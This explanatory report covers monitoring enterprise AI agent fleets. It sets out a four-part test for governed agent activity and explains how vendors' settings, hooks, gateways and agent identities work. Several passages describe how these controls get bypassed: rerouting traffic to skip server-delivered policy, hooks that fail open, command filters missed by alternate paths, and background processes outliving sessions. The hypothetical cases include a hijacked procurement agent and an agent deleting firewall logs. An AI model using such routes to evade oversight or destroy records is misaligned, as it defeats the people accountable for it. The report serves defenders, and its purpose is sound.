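# Monitoring fleets of AI agents and telling governed from ungoverned activity

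## Agent sessions, and why organisations lose track of them

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and tools carry them out. The tools may edit files, run commands, query a database or drive a web browser. Programmers were the first to adopt agents, through products such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot, and analysts, marketers and managers have begun to use similar products. A company's fleet is all the agents working for it, which may now run on staff laptops, on the servers that build and test its software, and in the data centres of outside suppliers. Monitoring a fleet means finding out which agents are running, for whom and under what rules, and keeping records good enough for someone else to check the findings.

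Many organisations cannot currently give that answer. Part of the reason is that employees have always adopted software that the IT department never approved, a practice known as shadow IT. Agents add to the difficulty because they act in their user's name, often where nobody is looking, and can create further software, including other agents.

### What happens in a session

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent keeps working. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) sets three conditions for an agent: it reaches a language model, it runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and it has tools that act on its surroundings. This definition covers both commercial coding assistants and home-made scripts of a few dozen lines, so counting agents by looking for installed products could miss some. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful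 adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six government cyber agencies from five countries, makes a similar distinction. It describes generative AI as producing text or images for a person to use, while agentic AI connects to other software and acts on it without waiting for a person at every step.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test. The program sends the model her request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with an action, such as running the test, and the program carries it out and sends back the output. The model's next replies might be to read the file named in the error message, make an edit and run the test again. The cycle continues until a reply contains no further action. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes it as three phases that blend into each other: gathering context, taking action and verifying results.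 A one-sentence request can lead to dozens of calls to the model and dozens of commands on the machine.

Providers charge for those calls by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. They also set rate limits, which cap the requests or tokens a customer may use within a period. Many agent programs can send telemetry, meaning records of their own operation.

A session is one continuous run of an agent on a task, from start to stop, including any agents it starts. The definition includes these because some systems create sub-agents on their own to handle parts of a task, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note. Not all vendors count this way. In Anthropic's Claude Code glossary, subagents run inside a single session and report only to their parent, but an "agent team", an experimental feature that is off by default, consists of several independent sessions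 with a lead, a shared task list and messages between members. A lead and the four teammates it starts are therefore five sessions in Anthropic's terms and one under the definition above. A session count from a vendor's dashboard can be compared with other counts only if the reader knows what the vendor counts as a session.

On the machine, a session usually takes the form of a tree of processes, which are running programs. When one program starts another, the operating system can show which is the parent. The agent is at the root, and below it are the command shells it opens, the programs those shells run, and often one or more MCP servers. These servers are programs that offer tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server on the same machine may run as a child of the agent. Other servers, and some local models,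 wait for connections at a listening port, a numbered network address on a machine. Canale and Soulis point out that some agents edit files or call web services from within their own process and never start a shell, which leaves only the agent's process in the tree.

### Where agents run, and how they reach a model

Agents are easiest to find on a laptop, because the organisation's management software can already list the processes running there. Containers, which are walled-off environments with their own files and processes, are harder. Canale and Soulis put agents inside containers and virtual machines out of scope for monitoring from the Windows host, because the agents' processes and network connections are not visible from the host. Build servers, which compile and test code whenever somebody changes it, start and finish their jobs unattended. Some agents never run on the organisation's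 hardware. GitHub's cloud coding agent, one of the examples in *Detecting Shadow AI*, edits files and runs tests in a cloud environment, so the laptop of the developer who gave it the task holds no trace of the work.

An agent may also run inside a program that nobody thinks of as an agent. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a software kit that lets programmers embed Claude Code's agent loop in their own applications. The kit includes its own copy of Claude Code, so most of these applications don't need it installed separately. If a finance team built an invoicing tool this way, a search of installed products could easily miss the agent inside it.

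The route from the agent to its model varies just as much. The table follows the list that Canale and Soulis give.

| Route | How it works | What the network traffic shows |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The agent calls the company that makes the model | The provider's address |
| Cloud reseller | A platform such as Azure OpenAI or Amazon Bedrock sells access to the model | A subdomain belonging to the customer |
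| Aggregator | A service such as OpenRouter resells hundreds of models through one interface | The aggregator's address, whichever model answers |
| Gateway or relay | A server in between passes the calls on, and its operator can log or refuse them | The address of that server, which may be any domain |
| Local model | A program such as Ollama runs the model on the machine | No outside traffic at all |

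With most agents, a user can switch routes by changing one environment variable, a named setting that programs read when they start. The traffic is encrypted and often passes through delivery networks that also serve unrelated websites. A security team that watches only for connections to the well-known providers covers only the route in the first row of the table.

### How the picture comes apart

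A hypothetical company has 300 developers, 320 laptops, 40 build servers and one account with a model provider. It has approved one coding agent, and its security team monitors usage on the account's console. On the first day, every developer uses the approved agent on a laptop through that account, so the console shows all of the company's agent use.

Then a developer installs a second agent because it suits her work better. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses the term shadow AI for AI technology outside an organisation's approved systems and processes, as summarised in Professional Security's *NCSC on 'Shadow AI'*. Where policy cannot meet the needs of the business, the NCSC expects employees to adopt new services before their employer has had time to assess them, as quoted in ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*. The habit seems to be well established among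 developers. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server, and some of those servers were missing from the central inventory. They also cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people worldwide in which 61% of employees had avoided revealing when they used AI.

A company can also lose track of an approved agent, because a developer can run it through her own account. The provider then records her sessions under a different customer, and they do not appear in the company's console. Frost (2026), in *Unsanctioned AI tools are a pervasive risk to the business*, cites a figure from the security vendor Netskope that 47% of people using generative AI at work did so through personal or unmanaged accounts. Frost works for a security firm and reports the number second-hand. The figure also covers all generative AI, perhaps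 mostly chatbots, so it shows that the practice is common but not how common it is for agents.

An agent on a laptop ordinarily acts with its user's credentials, whichever account pays for it. If it deletes a table, the database log names the developer, and the entry may look exactly as if she had typed the command herself. The agent can also use every permission it inherits from her, including any she never uses. ITPro's *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats?* cites research by Cyera, a data security vendor, in which people never used 96% of the permissions their employers had given them.

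Giving an agent its own identity helps with attribution, but it can also make misuse of the agent look legitimate. The agencies' guidance describes a hypothetical company whose procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action carries the trusted agent's identity, so the company detects the attack late. In another scenario, an insider asks a patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both and does so, deleting the evidence in the logs.

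So far the company has lost track only of agents that a person started. Agents also make things. A developer who wants a weekly summary of errors can have an agent write a script, schedule it and stop; the session is over and the script runs on. Canale and Soulis call such leftovers second-order shadow IT and include automations, packages, MCP servers and cloud resources among them. Some of the leftovers call a model themselves, which makes them agents, and what they create in turn is shadow IT of a third order. The cost of making a small tool has fallen a long way. Canale and Soulis cite press reports of a McKinsey survey from 2026 in which almost one respondent in three worked for an organisation that had passed up a software purchase because agentic coding tools would let it build the product itself. (Whether agents speed up skilled programmers on large code bases is a separate question,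 on which the paper cites a randomised trial that found them 19% slower.)

The security team might respond by opening a company account with each of the other vendors. That makes some of the sessions visible again, but in a separate console for each vendor's product. Each vendor defines sessions and identifies users in its own way, so somebody has to combine the lists. In the vendor study of developer machines mentioned above, 43% of developers ran two or more AI coding environments. Agents also turn up in products that nobody bought as AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a commentary from an industry association, lists plugins, no-code workflows and settings inside existing online software among the ways they arrive.

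After a year or two, some of the agents no longer have a purpose, or the person who set them up has left. A scheduled agent on one of the 40 build servers keeps running, with working credentials, for a project that ended in the spring. The Alliance notes in its commentary that an agent nobody formally took on is unlikely to be formally retired. Once a company loses track of an agent, nobody there can say whether its activity is ungoverned, meaning that it lacks an accountable owner, enforced settings, a policy check or an independent record.

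### How common unknown agents are

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. In the previous year, 82% had discovered agents they did not know about, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into AI agents.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's own commentary, 82% of enterprises reported discovering, in the past year, at least one "AI agent or workflow" that security or IT had not known about. The title of the press release overstates this result as 82% of enterprises having unknown agents in their environments. An agent is no longer unknown once a team has found it, so the figure does not measure how many organisations have unknown agents today. A "workflow" may also be ordinary automation with no language model choosing the actions.

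The 82% and the 68% seem to conflict, and the Alliance sees a contradiction, but both can be consistent with good monitoring. If both percentages refer to all respondents, at least half were confident and had also found an agent they did not know about. Organisations find unknown agents by searching for them, so a team with good discovery tools may report several and have sound reasons for its confidence, while a team that never looks will report none. The 82% therefore partly reflects how many organisations searched. Neither figure measures coverage, the share of actual agent activity that the monitoring records.

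Token Security, which sells tools for discovering and controlling AI agents, paid for the survey and wrote the questionnaire with the Alliance, whose analysts interpreted the data. The release mentions no random sampling, and people who have just found a stray agent have more reason to respond than those who have not. For a random sample of 418, the margin of error on the 82% would be about plus or minus four points, but that margin is a poor guide to the real error when respondents choose themselves. All of the 65% who reported an incident involving an agent also reported a material effect on the business. That result is hard to take at face value, and it suggests that respondents understood "incident" to mean an event that had already done harm.

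A survey like this can still show that many security professionals have found agents they did not know about, and it is a reasonable guide to where to search. Respondents most often found unknown agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%), followed by online business software with built-in automation (40%) and developer-built workflows (40%). The survey does not support claims about enterprises in general or show how many agents a typical organisation has missed.

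Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's study of its own discovery customers that comes closer to an estimate of coverage. It found that security programmes saw roughly a third of the organisation's real AI footprint. Companies that buy a discovery product probably had reason to suspect a gap, and the vendor benefits from a large one, so the figure is better read as one vendor's experience than as a norm.

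The NCSC, which has no such product to sell, issued its statement on 7 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* quotes David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, as saying that security teams "should not assume they are seeing the full picture". He added that organisations cannot hope to block connections to every possible AI tool. The NCSC advises them to reduce shadow AI rather than try to eliminate it, and to make it easy for staff to talk about the tools they want. This is sensible expert judgement, but the figure behind it again comes from a vendor. Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71% of UK employees have used unapproved consumer AI tools at work and that 51% do so every week. Drafting and answering messages was a typical use. These figures are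 good evidence that unapproved AI is widespread in Britain, but much weaker evidence for any claim about the number of agents.

Organisations report their weakest practice in retiring agents. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), the report of the January survey, 59% of organisations clearly document what an agent is for and 68% review its permissions, but only 21% have a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% are highly confident that they retire them fully. (A separate Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by another vendor, Strata, also gives a figure of 21%, but for organisations that keep a real-time register of their agents.) The sponsor's interest applies to these answers too, though respondents gain little by admitting that they lack a process.

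### What happens if agents create other agents

A low retirement rate would matter less if the amount of unapproved software levelled off on its own. Canale and Soulis present a small model of when this happens.

They begin with classic shadow IT. Each month the people who use unapproved tools add new ones at a rate κ per person, and the organisation loses a share δ of the existing stock, either because it finds and removes tools or because users abandon them. Writing *S* for the stock and *A* for the number of such users:

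*S*(next month) = (1 − δ) × *S* + κ × *A*

Removals grow with the stock but additions do not, so the two eventually balance. If all *N* employees use such tools, the stock settles at κ*N*/δ.

Agents change the equation in two places. People who use them create artefacts (scripts, automations, MCP servers and so on) at a higher rate, ρ. And a fraction φ of the artefacts are themselves agentic and create new ones at a rate σ, with no person involved. Writing *X* for the stock of artefacts:

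*X*(next month) = (1 − δ + σφ) × *X* + ρ × *A*

The product σφ is the number of new artefacts that an average existing artefact creates each month. If σφ is less than δ, the stock still settles, now at ρ*N*/(δ − σφ). If σφ is greater than δ, the stock grows exponentially, even if there are few employees. If the two are equal, the stock grows linearly without limit.

Canale and Soulis illustrate this with ρ = 0.5, or one new artefact per agent user every two months. The plateau they report implies σφ = 0.10, which would be the case if, for example, one artefact in five were agentic and each of those produced a new one every two months. With retirement at 0.05 a month, the stock grows in the long run by 5% a month, doubling about every 14 months. With retirement at 0.15, it levels off at 0.5/(0.15 − 0.10) = 10 artefacts per employee. The table shows both cases, assuming for simplicity that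 every employee uses an agent from the first month and the stock starts at zero.

| Time from the start | Artefacts per employee, retirement 0.05 | Artefacts per employee, retirement 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| 2 years | 22.3 | 7.1 |
| 3 years | 47.9 | 8.4 |
| 5 years | 176.8 | 9.5 |

For the 300 developers of the invented company, the difference after two years is between about 6,700 artefacts and about 2,100.

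Crossing the threshold does not by itself bring the number of artefacts back to its earlier level. The plateau of 10 is ten times the classic level in the same illustration, and a retirement rate of 0.11, just above the threshold, would give a plateau of 50. To return to one artefact per employee by retirement alone, the company would have to remove 60% of the stock every month. Canale and Soulis therefore treat retirement as one of several measures. Good approved tools reduce the number of people who use unapproved ones, tighter permissions and lists of permitted MCP servers slow down creation, and a policy on automations can lower the share of artefacts that are agentic. An organisation has to find its agents before it can retire them deliberately, and finding them is also how it would learn whether the other measures work.

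Canale and Soulis chose the model's parameters to show its different regimes rather than estimating them from data. They know of no measurement of σ, the rate at which agentic artefacts create others without a person. Their nearest evidence is an analysis of 177,436 agent tools, in which tools that change something, rather than only read it, went from 27% to 65% of usage between November 2024 and February 2026. That shows agents acting more, but not that their artefacts are creating others. If σ is close to zero, the model reduces to ordinary shadow IT with a faster supply. The model also grows exponentially above the threshold because it is linear, whereas in a real company budgets, attention and the supply of useful tasks would eventually run out. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this, and they do not claim that any organisation is above the threshold today.

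The model errs in the other direction by assuming that the organisation retires a fixed share of the stock. A security team of fixed size is more likely to retire a fixed number of artefacts. Suppose the invented company can retire 300 a month and users abandon none. Its developers add 150 a month, and existing artefacts add a tenth of their own number. If the team starts when there are 1,000 artefacts, the stock shrinks by 50 in the first month and keeps shrinking. If it starts at 2,000, the stock grows by 50 in the first month and keeps growing.

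## Deciding which agent activity counts as governed

A security team that can retire 300 artefacts a month has to choose which ones, and the choice depends on what the company means by "governed". Suppose the invented company's monitoring tools record 1,000 agent sessions in a week. Developers used the approved agent in 900 of them, signed in with the company account in 720 of those 900, and had the company's settings in force in 450 of those 720. The governed share is 90% if "governed" means using the approved agent, 72% if it also requires the company account, and 45% if it also requires the company's settings. More data would not show which definition is right, so somebody with authority over policy has to write one down before anyone can apply it.

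### Four questions and their evidence

The following test is a working definition, not a published standard. It restates the four requirements for governed activity (an owner, enforced settings, a policy check and an independent record) as questions. A session passes only if every part of the session passes.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | Evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the session? | A named person, still employed, who answers for it and can stop it | A login, a machine name or the budget that pays |
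| Which settings bind it? | The settings in force on that machine during that session, from a source the user cannot change | The policy file in the vendor's console |
| What checks its actions? | The decisions of a program that can refuse an action, and a test in which it refused one | An instruction in the prompt |
| Who holds the record? | Entries in storage that neither the agent nor its user can edit or delete | A transcript on the user's laptop |

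A login doesn't always identify an agent's owner, and some sessions start without a login. Anthropic lets companies run Claude Code's cloud sessions on their own machines, and people can start some of these from a Slack channel through a feature called Claude Tag. According to Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments reference*, channel sessions have no account, and by default anyone in the connected Slack workspace can start one, even without a Claude account. The company therefore has to name an owner for each channel in advance. Even complete records may not identify anyone. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* lists an option that adds the account name, the operating-system account and the machine name to Copilot's telemetry, but GitHub leaves it off by default.

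Evidence about an agent's settings has to come from the machine it runs on, because a policy saved in a console may never have reached that machine. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has a diagnostic command that reports whether the delivered settings loaded, the organisation has none, the fetch failed, or the program skipped the fetch.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three ways of learning where, why, how and by whom agents are used, which correspond to the questions about the owner, the check and the record. Agent identifiers would show that an agent took part in an interaction, and perhaps which one. Real-time monitoring would flag or stop bad behaviour as it happened, which suits clear rules such as limits on tools. Activity logs would record inputs and outputs so that investigators could trace an incident afterwards. The paper has no counterpart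 to the question about settings, probably because it concentrates on agents that a deployer runs as a service. A deployer already controls the configuration, but an employer whose developers run agents on laptops may not.

Chan and colleagues did not call for immediate adoption. They warned that information about people's agents might also be information about the people themselves, and said the detail collected should depend on the risk. A company could reasonably collect more detail about an agent that can reach its production database than about one that formats documents.

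The check needs its own question because a record helps only after the event. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies the economics and law of delegation, which deal with people who act on behalf of others, to AI agents. He argues that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) might not be effective when agents make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. If he is right, a log that somebody reads the next morning is a weak safeguard on its own.

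### Why two verdicts are not enough

Often the evidence doesn't answer one of the questions, for example because a laptop has been offline or a log has a gap. If the only verdicts are "governed" and "ungoverned", the team has to pick one without enough evidence.

Suppose the 450 sessions with the company's settings also pass on the other three questions, the evidence shows that something is missing in another 250, and the remaining 300 are unclear. Counting the unclear sessions as governed gives a governed share of 75%, but worse monitoring would raise that figure. If a telemetry feed breaks, sessions that the team would have found ungoverned become unclear and count as governed. Counting unclear sessions as ungoverned gives an ungoverned share of 55%, but that figure mixes proven failures with missing data, and the team will spend time accusing developers who did nothing wrong.

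The better course is to call the 300 undetermined. The team can then report that between 45% and 75% of the recorded sessions were governed, and the width of that range shows how much the missing evidence matters. It also separates two kinds of work. An ungoverned session needs an owner, a setting, a check or a record, while an undetermined one first needs better evidence. (The range covers only sessions that the tools recorded at all.)

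There is a real risk that people will use "undetermined" to avoid deciding awkward cases. It helps to set a deadline, after which someone senior must either accept the gap or fund the work to close it. Access decisions should also follow a stricter rule than reports. For example, an agent can be listed as undetermined in the monthly figures and still be refused the password to the production database.

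### Approved, observed, managed, governed, compliant

These five words often stand in for one another, and a good deal of confusion about agents comes from that.

Approval applies to a product, so an approved tool may still run under an unknown person's account with every safeguard off. Definitions of shadow AI, including the NCSC's, usually depend on approval. That is a sensible way to decide what to look for, but as a test of governance it would pass approved tools that are poorly controlled and fail a careful home-made one. Activity counts as observed if some record shows it, but appearing on a dashboard does not make an agent any better controlled.

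"Managed" is the most confusing term because vendors use it to mean different things. In Microsoft's preview of agent discovery, managed agents are those the organisation has sanctioned and registered with Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's directory of agent identities. Agents that are not registered or sanctioned are called shadow agents. In practice, the product sorts agents by registration. Registration may help to establish who owns an agent, but it does not show which settings were in force at a given time or whether any control could have blocked an action. An agent can therefore fail the four-question test despite being registered, or in principle pass it without registration.

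GitHub uses "managed" inconsistently, even within one page. Its *Agent management for enterprises* says that agents in the code editor Visual Studio Code are not managed through GitHub. Further down, the page describes a managed settings file that controls agents across Copilot's clients, and GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) lists Visual Studio Code as one of those clients. Both statements may be accurate, one about GitHub's agent controls and the other about Copilot's settings, but they leave it unclear whether an agent in the editor counts as "managed."

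Compliance concerns what the agent did. Governed activity can break a rule, and ungoverned activity can break none.

| | Compliant | Not compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Governed | An agent with an owner, enforced settings, a check and an outside record repairs a failing test | The same agent sends customer names to a forbidden website that its check did not cover |
| Ungoverned | A developer's private script uses a model to rename files in her own project, and harms nothing | An agent on a personal account uploads the company's source code |

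A policy that forbids all ungoverned agents would leave the lower-left cell empty, since every ungoverned session would break that rule. Counting breaches of that rule separately is more useful. Otherwise the compliance figure repeats the governance figure, and readers can't tell whether ungoverned agents do more damage. There will usually be less evidence for the lower row, because ungoverned sessions often lack a record of what happened.

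### What each control binds

Companies have four main means of governing agents: managed settings, hooks, gateways and separate agent identities. None of them answers all four questions alone.

Managed settings restrict the agent program. In Claude Code, neither the user's settings nor a project's can override them, according to Anthropic. An administrator can put them on the device or have the program fetch them from Anthropic's servers at startup and hourly after that. Anthropic describes the fetched settings as a "client-side control, not a security boundary", and says that a user on an unmanaged device can bypass them without administrator rights. Fetched settings on such a device therefore do not meet the test, however strict the policy is. Settings stored on the device are harder to change because the operating system can protect the file, though a developer with administrator rights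 on her laptop may still be able to change them.

Claude Code may also run without the company's fetched settings. By default, if the fetch fails on a machine that has never completed one, Claude Code warns the user and continues. An administrator can make it exit instead, but then nobody can start Claude Code while the server is unreachable. Claude Code skips the fetch if a developer has set an environment variable in her shell that points the agent at another provider or a relay. This rerouting therefore removes the server-delivered policy and also hides her traffic from monitoring of well-known providers.

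Some of the settings that administrators manage are only defaults that users can change. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* separates requirements, which users of its Codex agent cannot override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session. OpenAI's example puts the telemetry settings among the defaults, so a company that copies it lets users change how agent activity is recorded. Codex also runs without its cloud requirements if it cannot fetch them and has no valid saved copy. GitHub puts enforced settings and defaults in the same file. An administrator can block bypass mode, in which an agent runs commands and opens files without asking, but any user can change the administrator's choice of model for each conversation.

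Settings also differ in which agents and clients they cover. GitHub (2026) extended managed settings to the Copilot app and cloud agent, but the controls on bypassing prompts apply only to the interactive clients. One vendor's policy does not apply to another vendor's agents. On GitHub, for example, switching off Copilot's cloud agent leaves the Claude and Codex agents available until an administrator disables them separately.

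It also matters whether a program logs a violation or refuses to start. Anthropic's software for self-hosted sessions scans a code repository's settings for attempts to reach files outside the session's workspace, set environment variables, or switch off protections such as the sandbox, which isolates the commands an agent runs. In the default mode, "warn", the software logs a violation and starts the session anyway. In "enforce" it refuses to start the session, and in "off" it does not scan. A violation logged under "warn" is strong evidence that the session fails on settings, unless managed settings fix the same value. With the scan off, this source provides no evidence either way. Even in "enforce", the scan does not cover a repository's own hooks, its MCP configuration or its rules for shell commands, as Anthropic acknowledges.

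Hooks are programs that the agent must run at fixed points, such as before or after an action, and they can answer the question about checks. A hook can inspect a command before Claude Code runs it. If the hook denies the command, Claude Code blocks it and gives the model the reason. Anthropic points out that returning no decision doesn't approve the command, and the ordinary permission rules still apply. Small mistakes can disable a hook without anyone noticing. Crosley (2026) warns in *Claude Code Hooks Explained* that exit code 2 blocks an action, while exit code 1, the usual sign of failure on Unix systems, does not. A badly written check could therefore fail every time and let every action through, so the evidence should include a test in which the hook refused an action.

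Checks that read the text of a command can also miss the same command written another way. Anthropic gives the example of a rule against the download program curl, which matches the command as the model usually writes it but misses curl when it is called by its full path or inside another shell command. To control network access regardless of wording, Anthropic recommends a sandbox with a list of permitted domains. In a particularly strict version from GitHub, Copilot blocks all use of models and tools if it cannot enforce the required sandbox. The check can also be placed in the system that the agent acts on. In a course on hooks as approval gates, Anthropic describes a hook that requires a change ticket before a production release. It advises having the production server check the ticket too, because a user could get past the hook by giving that server a harmless name. The gate also fails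 if the agent can write to the ticket records.

A gateway governs only the model calls that pass through it. It can show who signed in, and its owner can refuse service. But Anthropic says that its gateway does not force calls to go through it, and that a developer with her own credential can still call the provider directly. Preventing this requires blocking direct calls on the network. The gateway's audit events for model calls record which upstream service answered and the response status. They are useful evidence that the model was called, but they do not show what the agent did afterwards, such as which file it deleted.

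A separate identity lets other systems distinguish the agent from its user. For self-hosted sessions, Anthropic gives a user's session access to code through that user's GitHub token, and a bot's session access through a token belonging to the organisation's app. The organisation then needs its own register to trace the app to a responsible person. Chan and colleagues proposed attaching an "agent card" to an identifier. The card could list the agent's user, its permissions and whether a person or another agent had deployed it. Even a perfect identity only attributes actions, and in the cyber agencies' procurement example the identity helped to hide the attack.

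### Six hard cases

Most disputes will be about activity that passes some of the written test's questions but not others. The test should settle the common cases in advance.

If a developer runs the approved agent on her personal account and the company relies on the vendor's servers to deliver its settings, the session is ungoverned. Claude Code receives the settings of whichever organisation owns the credential, and GitHub enforces its server-managed settings for users whose licence comes from the enterprise. However, GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* says that settings loaded locally remain active when users change accounts. A session on a company laptop could therefore be governed, despite breaking the rule about accounts, if a check is enforced and a record goes to the company. Conversely, a build job that uses the company's own Claude Console key does not receive the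 settings from the company's Team or Enterprise organisation, because Anthropic treats the Console organisation as separate.

When an approved agent is still installed but its telemetry has stopped, its status from that moment is undetermined. The developer may be on holiday, or she may have redirected the records. Claude Code also applies changes to its telemetry exporter only at the next launch, so a long session may still be sending records to the old address. If the gateway's log shows model calls after the telemetry stopped, the agent was running. The session is then ungoverned if the written test accepts only telemetry, but it may still be governed if the gateway's log is enough.

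A home-made script that calls its model through the company gateway is ungoverned if its author can change its settings and nothing checks what it does with the model's answers, even though its traffic is visible and carries someone's credential. The company need not ban the script. The author could run it from a reviewed copy that she cannot change alone, using a credential with narrow permissions, on systems that enforce their own rules and keep their own logs. There would then be a good case for counting it as governed, even though it isn't a commercial product.

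A governed session is harder to classify when it starts a second agent inside a container. The second agent shares the session and its owner, but not necessarily its settings. A container has its own files, and GitHub warns that its settings file does not restrict machines that lack it. Chan and colleagues observed in 2024 that methods for determining when an agent has created a sub-agent were lacking. The verdict should be undetermined until someone shows that the container's image includes the settings and the check, and that the record covers the second agent. If the image lacks them, that part of the session is ungoverned, so the whole session fails. The team should also look for processes still running after the session stops. When Anthropic's software stops a self-hosted session, it sends no signal to a background service that the agent left running, and the service ends only when the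 container or virtual machine is destroyed.

A scheduled cloud agent whose owner left the company in June has been ungoverned since then, even if it works perfectly, has good settings and keeps a full log, because nobody answers for what it does. Closing the former owner's account may not stop the agent. On Anthropic's gateway, a disabled user's session ends when its next renewal fails, but an agent that holds a key belonging to the organisation may have no link to that user's account. The company could avoid this gap with a rule that ownership passes to the line manager on the day someone leaves. Filling in the manager's name automatically on a form should not count unless the manager knows about the agent and can switch it off.

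Finally, a governed agent that does something the policy forbids usually remains governed, and the breach counts as a compliance problem. The team should still find out why the check allowed the action. If nobody had written a rule for that action, the check worked as designed and needs another rule. If the hook had been crashing since Monday, the agent had no working check, and every session since then was ungoverned, including the harmless ones.

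## Finding the agents on machines, networks and accounts

A security team can apply the four-question test only to agents it has found. The invented company has five places to search, listed roughly from least to most effort: its accounts with model providers, its code-hosting service, its software inventories, the machines themselves and the network. Searching the accounts only requires reading existing records, but searching the network may require installing a client on every laptop and decrypting its traffic.

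In each place, the team has to compare its findings with the list of approved tools. That list needs more than product names, because a search turns up keys, host names, MCP servers and nameless scripts as well as products like "Claude Code". The detector that Canale and Soulis built takes a list of approved tools, hosts and host suffixes. A company would do well to add the accounts, keys, MCP servers and code-hosting apps it has approved, with an owner for each.

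### Provider accounts and code repositories

An administrator can list the users and API keys (passwords that programs send with each call) on the company's account with a model provider. The team then checks which approved agent uses each key. A busy key that nobody can explain might belong to a home-made agent, a build job, or an ordinary program that asks a model one question and stops. Ten scripts can share one key, so the number of keys doesn't show how many agents there are. The search is quick, but it misses agents that use personal accounts, aggregators or local models.

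Cloud accounts should be searched too, because a team that already rents servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft can often use models there without a new supplier. Microsoft says its Defender security suite can find agents built on Microsoft, Amazon and Google platforms. It also notes that the underlying table holds several snapshots of each agent, so counting rows will overstate the number of agents.

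Code-hosting records matter most for cloud agents such as GitHub's, which leave no trace on a laptop, but they also hold traces of local agents. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 128,018 GitHub projects, which estimated that 22.2% to 28.7% used coding agents. They also cite a dataset of more than 456,000 pull requests (proposed changes to code) from five agents. A company can similarly search its own repositories for bot accounts, agent signatures in commits, build files that call a model, and files such as `.mcp.json`, which declare MCP servers for one project. The detector that Canale and Soulis tested reads MCP files only in the user's own profile, so a repository search can find servers that it would miss.

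The team can match bot accounts and MCP servers against the approved list by name. A configuration file is weak evidence that a server is in use, because 30 developers may have copies of the repository without any of them running the server. The file may also contain a key that the team can trace to a provider account. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, reports in *AI agents and MCP inventory* that it found 24,008 different secrets in public MCP configuration files in 2025. Repository searches miss agents that never commit code, and agents whose users commit the work under their own names with nothing to show that an agent did it.

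### Software inventories

Most companies already have a security or device-management product that lists installed software. The list includes desktop applications and perhaps editor extensions, but it doesn't show whether anyone uses them, and it misses home-made scripts.

Vendors have begun to offer agent inventories. Microsoft's, a Defender feature that was in preview in June 2026, works on Windows machines with a Plan 2 licence and Microsoft's antivirus in active mode. Each record gives the agent's name and version, its user and device, when Defender first saw it, any MCP servers detected, and whether it approves its own actions automatically. Defender makes one entry for each combination of user, device and type of agent. If a developer runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, the inventory lists one agent, so the number of entries does not show how many sessions there are.

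Defender looks for named products, so it does not cover home-made scripts. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, calls the range of agents that Defender will help protect narrow but important. Microsoft has announced that Defender discovers more than 20 agents on Windows and macOS, but its documentation mentions only Windows, so its Mac coverage is uncertain. A company with many Macs can check this by installing a known agent on one and seeing whether it appears.

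Matching by product name is easy but can mislead, because an approved agent running on a personal account still passes. To address this, GitGuardian reads the email address of the agent's subscription from configuration files on a schedule. It also reports whether its own hooks are installed for each agent, which helps establish whether the agent's activity is being checked.

Leftover folders can cause the opposite error, making an absent tool look installed. On the first author's workstation, Canale and Soulis found folders from three AI tools that were no longer installed. An earlier version of their catalogue also reported remains of GitHub's command-line agent, which wasn't on the machine. This happened because the Copilot software inside Visual Studio Code had started to use the same folder. A leftover folder is therefore only a reason to ask the developer about it.

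### What agents leave on a machine

To find agents that have no product name, a scanner has to look at what programs are doing. Canale and Soulis sort the evidence on a Windows machine into six layers, of which only runtime and network show what is happening now. Identity covers the program's name, location and publisher. Runtime covers its command line, the processes above and below it, and the modules it has loaded. Network covers its connections and listening ports. Installation covers install records, extensions and packages. Configuration includes settings folders, MCP definitions and the variables that set the route to a model. History covers the traces Windows keeps of past runs and the dates on an agent's own history folders.

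They also divide agents into nine classes. The table lists the layers where they expect the main evidence for each class and omits layers where traces appear only occasionally.

| Class | Examples | Layers with the main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code, Codex CLI | Identity, runtime, network, configuration, history |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop, ChatGPT desktop | Identity, network, installation, configuration, history |
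| Code editors built around AI | Cursor, Windsurf | Identity, network, installation, configuration, history |
| Agents inside other editors | GitHub Copilot, Cline | Network, installation, configuration |
| Local model programs | Ollama, LM Studio | All six |
| Browsers and extensions with agents | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
| Frameworks and software kits | CrewAI, Claude Agent SDK | Network, installation |
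| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model and runs commands | Runtime, network |
| Agent infrastructure | MCP servers, relays, automated browsers | Runtime, configuration |

The classes overlap. For example, a single Claude Code session can run as an editor extension, start MCP servers and reach its model through an aggregator, so it would belong in several rows.

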